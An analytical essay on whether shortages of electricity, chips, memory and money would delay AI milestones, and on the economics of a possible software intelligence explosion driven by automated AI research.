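People who expect electricity to delay AI can reasonably reply to the argument from cost that paying more helps only if somebody has power or equipment to sell. When turbine factories are sold out years ahead, a higher bid mostly decides who gets the next turbine. The generators that Anthropic is buying, for example, were already on order for another buyer. AI companies may well get the equipment they need, because they use only a few percent of US electricity and can outbid almost everyone. But other customers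 then face higher prices or shortages, and voters may object. TechRadar expects the Democrats' victories in the November 2026 elections to make it harder for the Trump administration to exempt polluting plants from environmental rules.

Wood Mackenzie doubts that on-site plants can fill the gap. It calculates that the US needs 16.4 GW of new gas capacity a year until 2035, but builders added only 4 GW a year between 2023 and 2025. The power demand of AI servers can also swing repeatedly by more than half of its maximum within a second, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. These swings can damage gas engines and turbines unless batteries absorb them. Wood Mackenzie thinks only the richest and most capable companies can manage this, and it describes flexible connections as a stopgap until new transmission lines arrive in five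 to ten years.

US companies built more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, or about 44 GW a year, so 16.4 GW of gas capacity is well within what the industry has done before. Manufacturers would still need several years to expand their turbine factories. The difficulty for technical firms with little money matters less for AI timelines, because the companies closest to the milestones are among the richest.

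So far, a shortage of power has not visibly slowed growth in total AI capacity. Since CSIS called electricity the binding constraint, that capacity has reached 30 GW, and the size of the largest site has kept doubling every ten months. The full title of the IEA's 2026 announcement *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* also mentions "tightening bottlenecks". Delays at nearly half of the capacity planned for 2026 suggest that growth might have been faster with more power, but it is difficult to say by how much.

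The next few years will be harder because the same percentage growth requires far more equipment. If worldwide AI capacity doubled every year from 30 GW, it would reach 960 GW by the end of 2030, almost three quarters of all US generating capacity today. Ostrovsky's optimism applies to a much slower path, in which US AI capacity reaches 100 GW by then. If half of the 30 GW was in the US, the share EPRI assumes, that path requires growth of about 46% a year. A forecaster can expect supply to keep up with that path and still expect limited power to end the yearly doubling.

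A power shortage in the US might not extend to other countries. The research group BNEF projects that data centres will account for 38% of the growth in electricity demand in the US between 2024 and 2030, but only 6% in China (Energy Connects, *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*). American companies could build data centres in countries with spare power. Chinese companies have the power at home, though US export controls restrict their access to the best chips.

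### Which milestones would a shortage delay?

Research automation is probably the least exposed to power shortages, because a company short of power can choose how to use what it has. According to Bloom Energy, running models for users accounts for more than half of AI computing, so a company could serve fewer customers and give more of its chips to research. It would lose revenue it needs for the next data centre, so it could not do this for long without generous investors.

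An electricity shortage would mostly limit how widely companies could use cognitive automation. EPRI estimates that each H100 chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts of data-centre capacity. At one chip each, ten million drop-in AI remote workers would therefore draw 15 GW, half the capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. A hundred million would draw 150 GW, or about 39 GW four years later if efficiency kept improving by 40% a year. A power shortage at that point would mean high prices and waiting lists for AI workers.

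### Reactors, fusion and solar power in orbit

AI companies have also invested in energy technologies that are not yet ready. Each is a replaceable input, so it is on the critical path (meaning it has no slack) only if existing sources can't supply enough electricity by the time AI needs it.

Nuclear power has the best-documented dates. Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, plans to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in 2028, which will supply 835 megawatts under a deal with Microsoft. CSIS expects the first reactors of several new designs by roughly 2030, but no significant contribution from them until the mid-2030s. Legal 500 puts small modular reactors, which would be mass-produced in factories, five to ten years away. Even Simon Irish, who runs a company developing such a reactor, says in *The grid will fall short of AI's power needs* (2026) that no single option is fast,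 firm and large enough.

Fusion companies have announced early dates for small amounts of power. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant of at least 50 megawatts, starting in 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems says its first plant, of about 400 megawatts, will run in the early 2030s. Both companies set these targets before fusion had supplied power to any customer. If Helion meets its date, its plant will provide 2% of the power for the million-processor site.

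Solar panels in orbit could power data centres without a grid connection or interruptions at night, and *Works in Progress* mentions that Google is exploring a data centre in space. Google announced in November 2025 that it would launch two test satellites by early 2027. It estimated that data centres in space could become competitive if launch costs fell to about $200 per kilogram, which it thought might happen by the mid-2030s.

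| Source of power | Stated date or wait |
|---|---|
| Gas-fired generators in Anthropic's order | Within two years, so by late 2028 |
| Restarted reactor at Three Mile Island | 2028 |
| New large gas turbines | About six years, so late 2032 |
| First fusion plants | 50 megawatts from 2028, 400 megawatts in the early 2030s |
| Small modular reactors | Five to ten years, so 2031 to 2036 |
| Solar-powered data centres in orbit | Competitive by the mid-2030s if launch costs fall far enough |

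A forecaster who expects human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, as Kurzweil did, can largely ignore new reactors, fusion and orbital solar power, because they will arrive too late to supply much of the electricity for it. On that forecast, the power would come from gas, solar and the existing grid. If the forecast is for the mid-2040s, when Kurzweil expects the singularity itself, all three technologies would arrive at least a decade earlier if they meet their stated dates, as would new transmission lines and gas turbines. A five-year delay to fusion would then hardly matter.

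New reactors matter most to forecasts between those two, for the 2030s. By then, AI companies may want hundreds of gigawatts, and the easiest sites for gas and solar may be gone. The National Center for Energy Analytics thinks the US is technically able to meet demand with gas for now and that the obstacles are mainly institutional and regulatory, but it expects nuclear and solar power to meet more of the growth after 2030. If power was short then, new reactors could bring a milestone forward. They would be necessary only if gas, solar and batteries together could not grow any further, for example because governments restricted gas or local opposition made land unavailable. Reactors are much less likely to be necessary for research automation, which a few companies could reach with a few large sites, than for physical transformation, which requires the energy supply itself to grow many times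 over.

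## How much delay would slower growth in computing power cause?

Besides electricity, AI companies could run short of chips, memory, training data or money. A shortage of any of these delays AI by slowing the growth of effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. For example, if a new algorithm gets the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute triples on the same chips.

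### Which input runs short first?

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, estimated the largest training run one developer could carry out by the end of the decade. It considered the limits set by power, chips, data and latency (the time lost because each step of a training run has to wait for the one before). For power and chips, it projected supply from utilities' and manufacturers' plans and assumed that one company could get 10–40% of it. It then converted each limit into a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that make up a training run.

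| Input | Largest training run possible by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A training run needs all of these inputs, so the lowest limit determines how large it can be. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, which is 10,000 times the computation it estimates for GPT-4. It expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips. Latency would matter only if developers overcame the other limits.

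So far, training runs are on course for that figure. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The remaining 400-fold increase would take 3.7 years at that rate, or 4.3 years at the fourfold rate that the 2024 study assumed. Either way, developers would reach the figure in 2029.

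The shortage within chip production has moved from one component to another. An AI chip combines processors, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds them data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Packaging was the scarcest of these in 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, could package roughly 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023. The study projected that chip production would grow by 30–100% a year. According to later figures from Epoch AI, TSMC's packaging capacity reached about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Its growth was above the study's range in 2024 and near the top of it in 2025.

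As packaging constraints eased, memory became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four leading US chip designers used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) produced in the second half of 2025. Newer chips also need more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the shortage to continue through 2027, but manufacturers now expect it to last longer. Samsung has sold all its 2027 HBM4 output and expects shortages into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, which it attributes to difficult manufacturing processes and the time needed to build new plants, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026).

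Both companies profit when customers expect a long shortage and sign contracts early, so their forecasts may be too pessimistic. But they also have reason to expand cautiously, because a manufacturer that built too much would be left with expensive idle plants. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, discusses the risk that the present shortage will end in overcapacity.

Processors have been less of a problem because AI uses a small part of the supply. The four designers took about 12% of advanced processor output in 2025, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and computers. In principle, AI chips could use about eight times as much before taking the entire supply. To expand the total, manufacturers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In October 2026, ASML said its planned supply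 for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. It had already planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2028 and was looking for ways to add more, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

AI companies may run short of money before they run short of hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. It estimates that this spending grows fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. At fourfold growth, Anthropic would spend $640 billion a year by late 2028 and $2.6 trillion by late 2029, which is about the size of Italy's economy. Investors would have to expect enormous revenues to fund that. Some already fear that AI spending will slow. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix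 says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since mid-year, partly because of this fear.

These constraints have not stopped rapid growth. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is well below the sixfold growth of 2023, but there is no statistically significant sign of a further slowdown.

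### From slower growth to a delay

Growth in effective compute multiplies from year to year, so the calculation of a delay uses logarithms:

years to target = log(growth still needed) ÷ log(yearly growth in computing power × yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency).

Suppose a milestone needs a thousand times more effective compute than today's best models used. If computing power grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches the target in about 2.6 years. If computing power only doubles each year but algorithms improve as before, effective compute grows sixfold a year and reaches the target in about 3.9 years.

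Algorithmic progress might slow down too. On a logarithmic scale, doubling each year is 43% as fast as growing fivefold. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, efficiency grows by 3 to the power 0.43, or 1.6-fold a year. Effective compute then grows only 3.2-fold a year, and the wait is 5.9 years.

| Growth still needed | Computing power grows 5-fold a year, algorithms 3-fold | Computing power grows 2-fold, algorithms 3-fold | Computing power grows 2-fold, algorithms slow in proportion |
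|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |
| A thousandfold | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 5.9 years |
| A millionfold | 5.1 years | 7.7 years | 11.8 years |

The targets in the table are invented, because nobody knows how much effective compute any of the three milestones needs. The same slowdown causes a delay of a few months if the milestone is a tenfold increase away, and several years if it is a millionfold increase away. Research automation covers a narrower range of work than cognitive automation, so it may well need less effective compute, in which case a slowdown would delay it less. More effective compute alone may not be enough for either.

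A shortage that lowers computing power once causes much less delay than one that lowers its growth rate. If a factory fire halved the chips available for training but growth then continued at 15-fold a year, the delay would be about three months, whatever the target. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, similarly reports that its own forecasts depend far more on the growth rate than on the starting level.

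Even if AI companies stopped increasing their budgets, computing power would still grow, because chips get cheaper. The 2024 study found that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, reaching the thousandfold target would take 4.8 years if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, and 11.8 years if their progress slowed in proportion to the growth in computing power. A forecaster who expects investment to level off therefore needs to judge whether algorithmic progress would continue without rising investment.

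### Does algorithmic progress depend on computing power?

Slower growth in computing power would probably slow algorithmic progress too, since developers find better algorithms partly through large experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite an Epoch AI analysis which found that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. In one calculation, they assume that training runs use only a tenth of the total.

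Some algorithmic improvements may also save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Part of the measured progress in algorithms would then come from the growth of the runs, and it would slow if they stopped growing, even if researchers had as many good ideas as before. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write that a fuller measure of efficiency should include this dependence on scale, and that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computing power.

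The historical record doesn't show how strongly progress depends on computing power. Computing power, research staff and algorithmic efficiency have all grown quickly over the same years, so the record would look much the same if progress came mainly from having more researchers. Separating the two effects would require observing a company whose computing power stalls while its staff keeps growing, and no leading company has been in that position for long. Developers might also respond to a chip shortage by putting more effort into algorithms, which METR expects to offset part of the slowdown.

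A forecaster can assume that algorithmic progress depends partly on computing power. If half of algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to computing power and the other half continued unchanged, reaching the thousandfold target would take about 4.7 years, between the 3.9 and 5.9 years in the table. This seems a more reasonable starting point than either extreme, although the even split is a guess.

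The speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues use the length of tasks that AI can complete to estimate a rate of 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Their estimate includes gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

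The delay caused by a slowdown varies widely across that interval. If algorithmic efficiency grows 1.9-fold a year, slowing the growth of computing power from fivefold to twofold a year delays the thousandfold target by about two years, or four if algorithmic progress slows as well. If efficiency grows 37-fold a year, the delays are about 0.3 and 1.7 years. Fast algorithmic progress makes growth in computing power matter less, but only to the extent that algorithms can keep improving without it.

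### Time horizons under a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency A improves according to a standard economic model of research:

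dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The left side is the rate at which efficiency improves, E is the computing power used for experiments, and the exponent λ measures how strongly experiments speed up progress. A positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more experimentation than the last, as happens when researchers find the easy ideas first. Efficiency can then sustain a steady percentage growth rate only if E keeps growing, and in the long run efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If computing power for training and experiments grows half as fast, so do algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon.

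They estimated the delay using OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under these projections, OpenAI's computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

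The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI reaches a given horizon later, so more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slow growth. Milestones reached before 2028 are not delayed. On these assumptions, a slowdown at the end of the decade would hardly change a forecast of research automation in 2027, but it could add many years to a forecast for the mid-2030s.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training computation. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with computation, and a single slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation within them. By their estimate, ten times as much training computation makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They also found signs of diminishing returns at the highest levels of computation.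 When they allowed for these, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

This test supports the link between training computation and time horizons. It can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on computing power, because the algorithms within each family do not change. The authors assume that it does, but call this assumption contestable. They also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on research staff as well as experiments. In that version, halving the growth of computing power reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because computing power still affects training directly and OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its computing power.

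Horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so the dates in the forecast are probably too late. The faster growth also counts against a strict link with computing power, whose growth does not seem to have sped up to match. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and growth in new capacity worldwide was slower than in 2023. Part of the explanation may be that models since OpenAI's o1 have used more computation while working on a task. Whitfill and colleagues leave this computation out of their measure.

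### Will growth slow from 2027?

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power. In the essays, Ord argues that much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and from letting models work longer on each question. Developers could expand both quickly because both started from a low level. But each further unit of computation spent on reinforcement learning brings little improvement, and letting a model work longer makes each use more expensive.

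*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the supply of computing power and training text. It projects that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so matching the growth of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. It also projects that natural text will run out at about the same time, and suggests that reinforcement learning may mostly draw out abilities a model already has. If this is right and the models of 2030 are still not good enough, the remaining progress might take decades.

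The cost of running models is the weaker part of this case. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Its *AI scaling* page also reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Reasoning that is too expensive one year may therefore be affordable the next. According to the 2024 study, web text could indeed run out within about five years, but images, video and AI-written text could take training further.

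The argument from supply is harder to answer. The leading developers have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their use keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's total grows 2.5-fold, they will use all of it by about 2028. They would have to slow down earlier, because Google, Meta and others need chips too. From then on, a developer could grow faster than the total only by taking share from its rivals, though it could still move chips from serving customers to training for a while.

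Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends in computing power, investment, data and energy can continue to 2030, and that the most credible reasons for a slowdown are investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. It seems reasonable to expect the computation used in the largest training runs to grow more slowly towards the end of the decade, perhaps 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. If algorithmic progress continued at threefold a year, reaching the thousandfold target would then take 3.4 years, or 4.5 if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion.

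*AI in 2030* also says that growth could rise above the trend if AI does a substantial part of AI research. The model Whitfill and colleagues use rules out a software intelligence explosion because, in it, experiments limit progress no matter how many researchers there are. They say their forecast holds only until such an explosion begins, if one is possible.

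## Could AI speed up its own development without more chips or power?

A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating AI progress in which AI improves its own software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. If one is possible, shortages of chips and electricity could still delay the automation of research. But they would delay later progress much less, because most of the gains would come from better algorithms instead of new hardware.

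### The feedback loop

An AI company runs many copies of a model that can do AI research. The copies find better algorithms, which let the company train a more capable model on the same chips. The company can also run more copies, since each one needs less computing power. The new copies then do more research than the old ones.

Part of this loop already operates, with AI helping human researchers write code and run experiments. Whether the loop speeds up by itself depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Forecasters summarise this as the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. In the research equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use, r equals λ/β. If AI does all the research and nothing else runs short, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

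Suppose AI has just taken over all the research and efficiency doubles in the first eight months, a rate close to the threefold yearly growth assumed earlier. The company can now run twice as many AI researchers. At r = 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the first, so they finish it in 5.7 months. At r = 0.5, it takes four times as much research, and they need 16 months.

| Returns to research, r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings |
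|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | about 680 years |
| 0.83 | 8 months | 9.2 months | 10.6 months | 14 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 7.1 months | 6.4 months | 4.2 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 5.7 months | 4 months | 2.2 years |

Ten doublings multiply effective compute about a thousandfold without any new chips. In the earlier example, fast growth in both computing power and algorithmic efficiency produced the same gain in 2.6 years. At r = 2, AI achieves it slightly sooner on existing chips alone. At r = 0.83 it needs 14 years, so the supply of new chips still matters a great deal. All of these times would be shorter if the first automated researchers greatly outnumbered the human ones they replaced, as Forethought expects.

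Published estimates of r lie on both sides of the threshold of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values of 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models, and Forethought's range of 1 to 4. The uncertainty ranges for chess and vision both include 1.

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would certainly follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress could still slow down if returns to research were low enough.

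### Can more thinking replace experiments?

With a fixed stock of chips, a company could run more and more automated researchers but not more experiments. How much this matters depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort, and an explosion would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers. They consider this fairly implausible.

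At σ = 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the share of research spending that goes to thinking. That could be hard, because AI research depends heavily on computing power. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimates, based on computer vision, that deep-learning research is about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that is a fair guide to the share, r would have to exceed 3.

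There are reasonable arguments both for and against the view that research effort can largely substitute for computing power. Researchers with more time to think can design experiments carefully, discard weak ideas before testing them, and try the rest on small models first. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so at some point they have to test it at scale.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If computing and researchers can easily substitute for each other, companies should have responded by giving each employee much more computing power. Whitfill and Wu regressed the logarithm of research computing power per employee on the logarithm of wages divided by the price of computing,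 and the slope is their estimate of σ.

In the baseline version, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes. In the other version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that what counts is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, measured by dividing research computing power by the computing power used for training. The estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

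A hypothetical example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, computing becomes ten times cheaper, and a company gives each researcher 400 times as much of it. The company has responded very strongly to the lower price, and σ is 2.6. But suppose the largest training runs have also become 400 times bigger. A full-scale experiment now costs 40 times as much, and each researcher still runs the same number of them. The company has not replaced any experiments with thinking despite the higher price, so σ is zero by this measure.

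The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not observe how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Many of the wages are also estimates from job postings and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu report that the baseline result held in all their checks, but when they calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell to 0.89, just below the threshold.

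Even a reliable estimate of σ for the past might not apply once AI automates research. Human research teams have never had thousands of times more thinking per chip, and σ could be lower under those conditions. But AI might also become much better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. It would then get more out of the same chips, and the loop could continue for longer than the second version implies.

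Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which a company would randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Why the loop may weaken

Cunningham and colleagues model the loop as a chain in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. Each step has an elasticity, which is the percentage it changes when the step before it changes by 1%. The strength of the chain is the product of these elasticities. Existing discoveries also have a direct effect, making new ones easier or harder to find. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if the direct effect and the strength of the chain add up to more than 1.

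The sum can rise or fall over time. Human labour could become the bottleneck if AI writes good code but is poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. Computing power could run short for experiments, training, or running the automated researchers. If progress depends on better training data, faster work on algorithms may have little effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite one writer who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and a study that finds that most algorithmic progress makes existing data go further.

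How much of its own training data AI can make depends on the type of work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AI can generate many mathematics problems and keep only the answers that prove correct. It can do something similar with code, but it may still need data from people or the physical world in fields where answers are harder to check. AI could therefore improve very quickly at the work of AI researchers but slowly at other office work. Research automation would then come well before cognitive automation, and an explosion in the first might have little effect on the second for some time.

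The loop might also produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total required would fall only by half. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level software that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can improve at most twofold.

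The loop would also weaken if better algorithms mostly helped larger training runs. Tadepalli cites a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that would help at any scale. If future discoveries are similar, AI working with a fixed supply of chips could make little use of them. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different ones.

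### A rough estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, gaining one point takes about 15% more effective compute. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so r is about 1. Gaining one point therefore takes about 15% more research effort, and the loop sustains itself only if each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

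Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

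The true figure may be lower than 9%, since they think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which would make each point worth only 2–4%. The loop would then have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger to reach the threshold. But the loop could have become strong enough recently, even if the average over the period is too low. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold.

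It is also unclear how much faster research goes when researchers become more productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a productivity uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that progress would double if staff worked about five times faster. Their disagreement is largely about how far computing power limits research. If σ were close to zero, even the tenfold larger uplift might not double progress.

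### Efficiency and capability

In most models of the loop, enough weak AI researchers can replace one strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates progress in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from progress in efficiency (how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks).

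Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research, and an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI does a limited set of tasks with very little compute, but people still do the rest and slow overall progress. If only capability improves fast enough, the company spreads a same-sized AI workforce over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns mainly from the falling computing cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combining this with three estimates based on training costs, he finds that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by the logarithm of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

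Nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizons. Based on how skilled people divide their working time among tasks of different lengths, he finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the growth due to larger training runs, he estimates capability returns of 3.45.

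| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

The simulations draw each uncertain input from a plausible range. Tadepalli chose those ranges himself, so he warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

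The result depends on the model's assumption that computing power only runs the automated researchers and has no other use. Tadepalli states that the model cannot show whether a shortage of computing power for experiments or training would prevent an explosion. Leaving out experiments probably makes his estimate of efficiency returns too high, because he divides past gains by staff growth alone, although growing numbers of experiments also helped produce those gains. If research input instead tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for staff and chips together, the estimate would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. Changing the efficiency measure affects the estimate even more. It is 1.36 using the science test alone and about 0.1 using the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at any scale.

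Other omissions could make the model too pessimistic. It never reaches full automation, because some tasks always remain for people. It also treats AI that has better judgement than the best human researchers as merely more efficient.

### What the companies have measured

Most of the direct evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development comes from the companies that would benefit if it did. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, access to this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, and the existing evidence is not enough to forecast automated AI research.

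OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

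OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Its supply of chips had grown considerably over that period, so the increase can't all be due to agents. In August, new security rules restricted work on its most advanced models, and the computing power allocated to them fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers have more useful experiments to run than their chips can handle. OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as AI removes other limits.

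Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is also self-reported. The company divided its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic has published only the combined shares, so outsiders cannot check the individual ratings.

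The index can rise quickly without research speeding up as much. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking up any staff time, the same people could do about 1.35 times as much work. They would need to hand over half their work to double their output, and more if they had to supervise it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. So it is unsurprising that Anthropic said in September it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress.

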